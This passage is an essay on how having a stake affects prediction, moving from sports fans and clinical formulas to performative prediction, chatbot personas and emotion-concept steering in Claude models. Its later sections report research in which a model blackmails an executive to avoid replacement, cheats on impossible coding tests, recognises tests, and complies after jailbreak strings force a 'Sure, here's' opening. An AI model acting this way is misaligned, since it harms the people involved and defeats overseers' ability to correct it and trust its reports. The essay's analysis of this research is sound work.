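In *Is optimism real?* (2012), Simmons and Massey offered fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Even for $50, a team's supporters were much more likely than neutral fans to pick that team. Optimism was also strong among people whose answers to later questions suggested that they believed their predictions, so Simmons and Massey concluded that the optimism was genuine.

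Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* describes a study by Bradley Love, Łukasz Kopeć and Olivia Guest in which fans collectively expected their favourite teams to win more than 300 games in a season. This was impossible, because 32 teams playing 16 games each could win only 256 in total. Sports reporters at ESPN were also too optimistic. If they were optimistic about the teams they cover, one cause might be that a reporter who thinks about one team all week can easily list reasons it will win, whether or not she wants it to.

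Laboratory studies have found less wishful thinking than the football studies suggest. In 1995 Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu described it as "elusive" after several experiments in which giving people a reason to want an outcome barely changed how likely they thought it was. A few dollars that depend on a result may be a much weaker stake than twenty years of supporting a team. Sport also leaves more room for interpretation than a draw from an urn with a known number of red balls, so hope can affect predictions more easily.

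People who want a particular outcome can still forecast well as a group. In prediction markets on the 2006 football World Cup, traders showed substantial biases, but the market prices were as accurate as professional bookmakers' odds. The biases of opposing teams' supporters partly cancel out, and an unbiased trader can profit by betting against them. This protection fails when nearly all the forecasters want the same outcome, as might happen when a company asks its staff whether their product will be finished on time.

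### Networks that depend on their own success

Forecasters with money or hopes at stake will survive either way, but with the third kind of stake, the predictor's continued functioning depends on the outcome. In 2022 Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven built a simple version of this stake into neural networks that classified pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. A programmer normally controls a network's learning rate, which determines how much each error changes its connections. In these networks, classifying a picture could excite or inhibit the artificial neurons that did the classifying, which would raise or lower those neurons' learning rate. A network that misclassified pictures risked damaging its ability to learn from later ones.

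The researchers also kept changing the labels, so pictures labeled as threes might later be labeled as sevens. The networks then had to unlearn the old answer as well as learn the new one. The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. They also did better when the speed of change varied.

A flexible learning rate could produce this result without any stake. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity by moving a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation, and the quantity suddenly jumps from 0 to 1. With a fraction of 0.1, its estimate after ten observations is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. With a fraction of 0.5, it is 0.999. But if the quantity stays constant and the observations are noisy, the faster learner's estimates have more than six times the variance. A learner that raises the fraction after a change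 and then lowers it again can adapt quickly and still have low variance when the quantity is stable. Engineers have used learning rates that respond to recent errors for decades.

One could separate the two explanations by recording how a vulnerable network's learning rate rises and falls, then imposing the same changes at the same times on a second network, whose own success doesn't affect its learning rate. If the second network adapted just as well, the benefit would come from the timing of the changes, which a programmer could supply to a network with no needs. If it did worse, the link between a network's own success and its learning would matter, as it might if each network makes different mistakes at different times.

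The networks have a stake in a weak sense, because their performance affects whether they can keep learning. Unlike Di Paolo's cell, they don't have to act to keep existing, and nothing suggests that they care. An adaptive learning rate may also be part of how need helps animals, since a hungry animal has good reason to quickly leave a place where the food has run out. The experiment therefore supports the idea that depending on success can help a learner keep up with change. It gives no reason to think that a learner without needs couldn't do the same, and it doesn't address whether anything has meaning for either kind of learner.

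### Formulas and AI forecasters

Statistical formulas have no stake in the outcome, but they often predict it at least as well as people who do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared simple formulas with clinicians in predicting, for example, whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies in 2000. Depending on the criterion, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. Markets, where people have money at stake, don't always beat formulas by much. *Prediction Without Markets*, by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, compared markets with polls and statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films, and found only a small advantage for the markets.

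These results show that a predictor can be accurate without a stake, but not that having a stake made the clinicians worse, because formulas have other advantages. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, and its designers have usually fitted it to hundreds of known outcomes, whereas a clinician may never hear what happened to her patients. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg separated some of these differences by fitting formulas to clinicians' own judgments, without using the actual outcomes. These formulas usually predicted slightly better than the clinicians whose judgments they were fitted to. A formula would have copied any consistent bias that came from a clinician's concern for her patients, so its advantage must have come mostly from applying her way of weighing the facts more consistently than she did.

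Meehl also described a case that favours the clinician. A formula might correctly predict each week that a professor will go to the cinema, but someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for the injury. Anyone who knows about the injury and understands how it affects getting to the cinema can correct the prediction, whether or not they care about the professor.

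AI systems now bring much more general knowledge to forecasting. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth out of more than 500 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of questions about current events. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Adjusted for question difficulty, the superforecasters' score was 0.081 and the best model's was 0.101. Both results are a year old, and models have improved considerably since, so AI forecasters can now do at least this well.

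Mantic's engineers had a good deal to gain from a high ranking, but their system did not. Developers adjust networks to reduce their errors, but statisticians adjust the weights of a formula for the same reason, and hardly anyone would say that the formula has something to gain. Superforecasters don't seem to have needed to be paid for accuracy either. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified them, paid participants a flat sum, although it did publish rankings. A tutorial of about an hour made its forecasters roughly 10% more accurate over the following year, which again suggests that knowing how to forecast matters more than the size of the reward.

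Simmons and Massey provide stronger evidence that hope distorts predictions than the comparison of clinicians with formulas does, because they compared people who forecast the same games and differed mainly in which team they wanted to win. Researchers could run a similar test on an AI system by training one copy of a forecasting model to bring about a certain outcome, leaving another copy unchanged, and having both estimate how likely that outcome is in cases neither can influence. If the first copy overestimated that likelihood, a goal alone would be enough to produce something like a fan's optimism, without any feeling of hope.

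## What changes when a predictor acts in the domain it predicts

Many predictors affect what they predict, unlike a football fan forecasting a game. A doctor's prognosis can change what the patient does, and a chatbot's prediction of the next word becomes the next word of its reply. A predictor that acts in its own domain can make mistakes that didn't appear when it was only observing. It can also be right because it caused the outcome.

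### Treating one's own act as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from a long record of which boxes she opened and what she found, but the record doesn't show that she knew where the prize was.

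The model's forecasts of the expert can't be improved. Before she moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she opens box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty, because her choice reveals what she knows.

Now the model chooses in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it imitates her by picking a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. The prize was there every time the expert opened box 1, so if the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it assigns probability 1 to winning. It would do the same after picking box 2, although its actual chance of winning is 1/2 either way.

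The mistake is in how the model applies Bayes' rule. It calculates the probability that the prize is in box 1 as

(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there and if it weren't. But the model chose blindly, and would have picked box 1 half the time in either case. Both numbers should be 1/2, which gives

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

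Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's choice as an intervention. The choice is then no evidence about the world, just as forcing a barometer's needle down is no evidence about the weather, so the model should learn only from what it finds in the box.

Applying this remedy requires knowing what causes what. Suppose that, in a different game, someone put the prize in whichever box the player had just chosen. Choosing box 1 would then guarantee the prize, and the model's certainty would be justified. The expert's record would look the same in both games.

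The error can also persist despite bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. A slightly careless expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator first pulls arm 3 and loses, the probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the imitator also counts its own pull as an expert's recommendation, the probability rises to 33%, even though the pull lost. In three sample runs of 20 pulls each, two imitators that made this error settled on a wrong arm. In three runs where the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

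A longer record of the expert's choices doesn't solve the problem, because it still leaves out what she knew. One solution is to let the learner act and have the expert say, after each move, what she would have done. Another is to let the learner see whatever guided the expert, for example by using glass boxes.

Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. When the customer says the menu has tacos instead, the chatbot agrees, then goes back to cheeseburgers. People who write "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" have usually read the menu. A model that writes the sentence as a guess, then treats it as if someone who had read the menu wrote it, will become more confident for no good reason. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear. Developers now also train chatbots by trial and error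 on their own output, which could teach a model to give its guesses less weight.

### Forecasts that change their target

Some forecasts affect the outcomes they predict, unlike the imitator's choice, which didn't move the prize. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this, which they called performative prediction. They call a forecast stable if it is still the best forecast of what happens after people act on it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes a stable forecast as a fixed point.

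Suppose the organisers of a village dance post a forecast of how many people will come. Ten people come regardless of the forecast. Others like a crowd, so more of them come when the forecast is higher, and total attendance averages 10 plus half the forecast. If the organisers post 10, about 15 people come. If they correct the forecast to 15, they get 17.5 on average, and if they post 17.5, they get 18.75. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 20, where the forecast equals average attendance.

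If the organisers had not posted a forecast, 10 people would have come to the dance, and a private forecast of 10 would have been accurate. The posted forecast of 20 is accurate only because another 10 people came after reading it.

Past records may not show how a forecast affects attendance. If the organisers had posted 10 every week, about 15 people would have come to the dance every week, and the records would look the same if 15 people came regardless of the forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) therefore treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention. The organisers would have to vary their forecast to find out what effect it has.

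Replacing each forecast with the last result doesn't always work either. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge when they expect a jam, and the number of cars per minute is 50 minus 1.5 times the forecast. The stable forecast is again 20. But a forecast of 18 brings 23 cars, a forecast of 23 brings 15.5, and a forecast of 15.5 brings 26.75, so each forecast misses by more than the one before. Someone who knew how drivers respond could calculate the stable forecast and announce 20 immediately. So understanding can be necessary for accuracy when a forecaster affects the outcome, even if the rule linking the forecast to the outcome is simple.

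The standard example from finance is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo showed in 2003 that the formula "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. A close match between the formula and later prices is therefore weak evidence that the formula described the market correctly before it changed traders' behavior.

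An accurate forecast can also be harmful. Suppose a bank sets interest rates by predicted risk of default. If it predicts that nobody in a group will default, it charges low rates and everyone repays. If it predicts a 50% risk for the same people, it charges so much that half of them default. Both predictions come true, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast for a fair coin toss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass a very demanding calibration test on outcomes it has shaped and still have the largest possible average error.

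Paying a forecaster for accuracy can give her a reason to prefer one outcome to another. If her forecast sets the interest rate, she does better when the borrowers are predictable. She could make them predictable by ensuring that everyone repays, or by charging so much that everyone defaults.

### The predictor and the assistant

Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further to answer users as a helpful assistant. The words it predicts become part of the conversation and affect what the user says next. This raises the question of who, if anyone, the user is talking to.

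In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus, in *Simulators*, compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks but have no goals themselves. Janus argued that the model is a simulator that can produce characters with many different goals without having goals of its own. Janus thought language models did not fit any of the three types of AI that, according to Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers had expected: an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions.

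The blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argued that nobody had properly written the character that chatbots play. The assistant began as little more than an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, without the past and personality of a character in a novel. The model has to infer what such a being would be like, partly from what people write about AI, so gloomy predictions about AI might help to make themselves true. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that he agreed with almost everything except the idea that talking about such risks has a substantial effect.

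*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. This supports nostalgebraist's mechanism, but the experimenters deliberately increased the amount of such text, so ordinary writing about AI may have a much smaller effect.

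Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offer the most developed account of such characters. They think a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training makes a malicious character more likely. The wider change doesn't occur if the training examples are altered so that the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then following instructions.

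Their account also explains a kind of attack on chatbots. The attacker finds an odd string of text that makes the reply to a harmful request begin with something like "Sure, here's". The model then treats this opening as evidence that the Assistant is complying, and carries on. This resembles the mistake with the boxes, except that what the Assistant says helps determine what kind of character it is, whereas saying that there are cheeseburgers doesn't put them on the menu. The model's own words can therefore be good evidence here, as in the game where the prize follows the player's choice.

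Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything a chatbot does. On one view, the predictor has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the predictor is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism chooses which character to show. For instance, a model trained to keep users talking might switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, even though none of the characters wanted to keep anyone talking.

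When given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a chat, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. Marks and colleagues take such results as evidence against hidden goals, since the model shows no consistent aims outside conversations.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. The user would ask a question about dice if it landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, it usually favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before its assistant training gave roughly even odds.

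The coin existed only in the text, and the next word determined which task would follow. As a forecast of a real toss, the prediction would look like a football fan's optimism, but here the word may be more like an item on the shopping list in Anscombe's example than an entry in the detective's record. The word was also part of the user's line, so the preference had spread beyond the Assistant's own speech. This counts somewhat against the operating-system view, although a general habit of steering text away from harm could produce the same result.

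This leaves open whether the predictor or the character it predicts takes part in the conversation. The predictor by itself resembles Hart's outside observer, since it works out what an assistant would say. The character, the Assistant, comes closer to Hart's participant, who treats rules as reasons, because it defends its claims and withdraws them when a user shows they are wrong. Users can question the Assistant and get an answer, and it can book their flights. Hamlet can't answer his audience or make them a promise, so his case doesn't show that the Assistant can't take part.

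There may also be no participant at all. Willison (2025) quotes the journalist Benj Edwards, who describes a language model as "a voice emanating from no one at all". This description fits the view that a participant must be able to bear the consequences of what it says. It is less useful for predicting what a chatbot will do, because the effects of training on insecure code make more sense if the chatbot has a fairly stable character that training can change. In April 2026 nostalgebraist reported, from subjective observations, that these characters seem increasingly incoherent. If others confirmed this, the character would be a weaker candidate for the participant.

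Kind (2025) points out in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people also speak as different characters, for example when they improvise on stage or adjust how they talk to suit their company. But an actor still needs food and shelter offstage, whereas nobody has shown that the predictor has needs of its own when the Assistant isn't speaking.

### Emotion concepts that influence behaviour

When a chatbot's underlying model predicts what a desperate assistant would do next, the chatbot does it, whereas an undertaker who predicts that a widow will sell her house doesn't sell it himself. The model's knowledge of how emotions affect people can therefore influence what it does, even if it has no separate motive.

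Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found such an effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories about each emotion, then subtracted the average for all the emotions to get that emotion's activation pattern. The patterns responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. When a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol, the pattern for "terrified" was stronger for a dangerous dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg.

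The researchers then added these patterns to the model's activations while it chose between pairs of activities. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the ratings use the standard chess scale, "blissful" would raise the chance of the model choosing an activity from 50% to 77%, and "hostile" would lower it from 50% to 15%.

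The patterns also affected how often the model engaged in serious misconduct. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. When the researchers added a little of the "desperate" pattern, this rose to 72%, and when they added "calm" instead, it fell to zero. They used an early version because the final one was too good at recognising the scenario as a test.

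On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when researchers strongly suppressed its "desperate" pattern and about 70% of the time when they strongly amplified it. In one example with the pattern amplified, the model cheated but wrote nothing that sounded desperate, so the pattern can change what the model does without changing its tone.

The "desperate" pattern somewhat resembles caring about an outcome. In one programming transcript, it grew stronger as the model's solutions failed and weakened after a trick passed the tests. The steering experiments show that it can also influence what the model does next, so it does more than represent other people's feelings.

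But the same patterns also represent the emotions of users and fictional characters, and Sofroniew and colleagues found none specific to the Assistant. The patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no such lasting state in the model. They point out that the model may not need one, since it can use the earlier text each time it produces a word.

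Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compares these patterns with emotions in living things. Fear, for example, changes what an animal notices, how fast it decides and what it wants. He argues that Claude's patterns change its output without reorganising the model in this way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise concludes that the evidence is about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns "functional emotions" but don't claim that the model feels anything. Their evidence comes from changing activations, so it doesn't depend on the model's self-reports, which the gaming problem makes unreliable. However, a system without feelings could also learn such patterns from human writing.

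A better test of caring would check whether a concern lasts. Researchers could mention early in a long task that a patient's safety depends on some detail, then fill the middle with unrelated work. At the end, the model could score higher by ignoring the detail, and nothing in the recent text would mention the patient. If the model protected the patient anyway, but stopped when the researchers suppressed a particular internal pattern, that would be evidence of something that works like caring. The researchers would still have to rule out that the model was simply following a general safety rule, perhaps by changing the story so that the detail no longer affected anyone.
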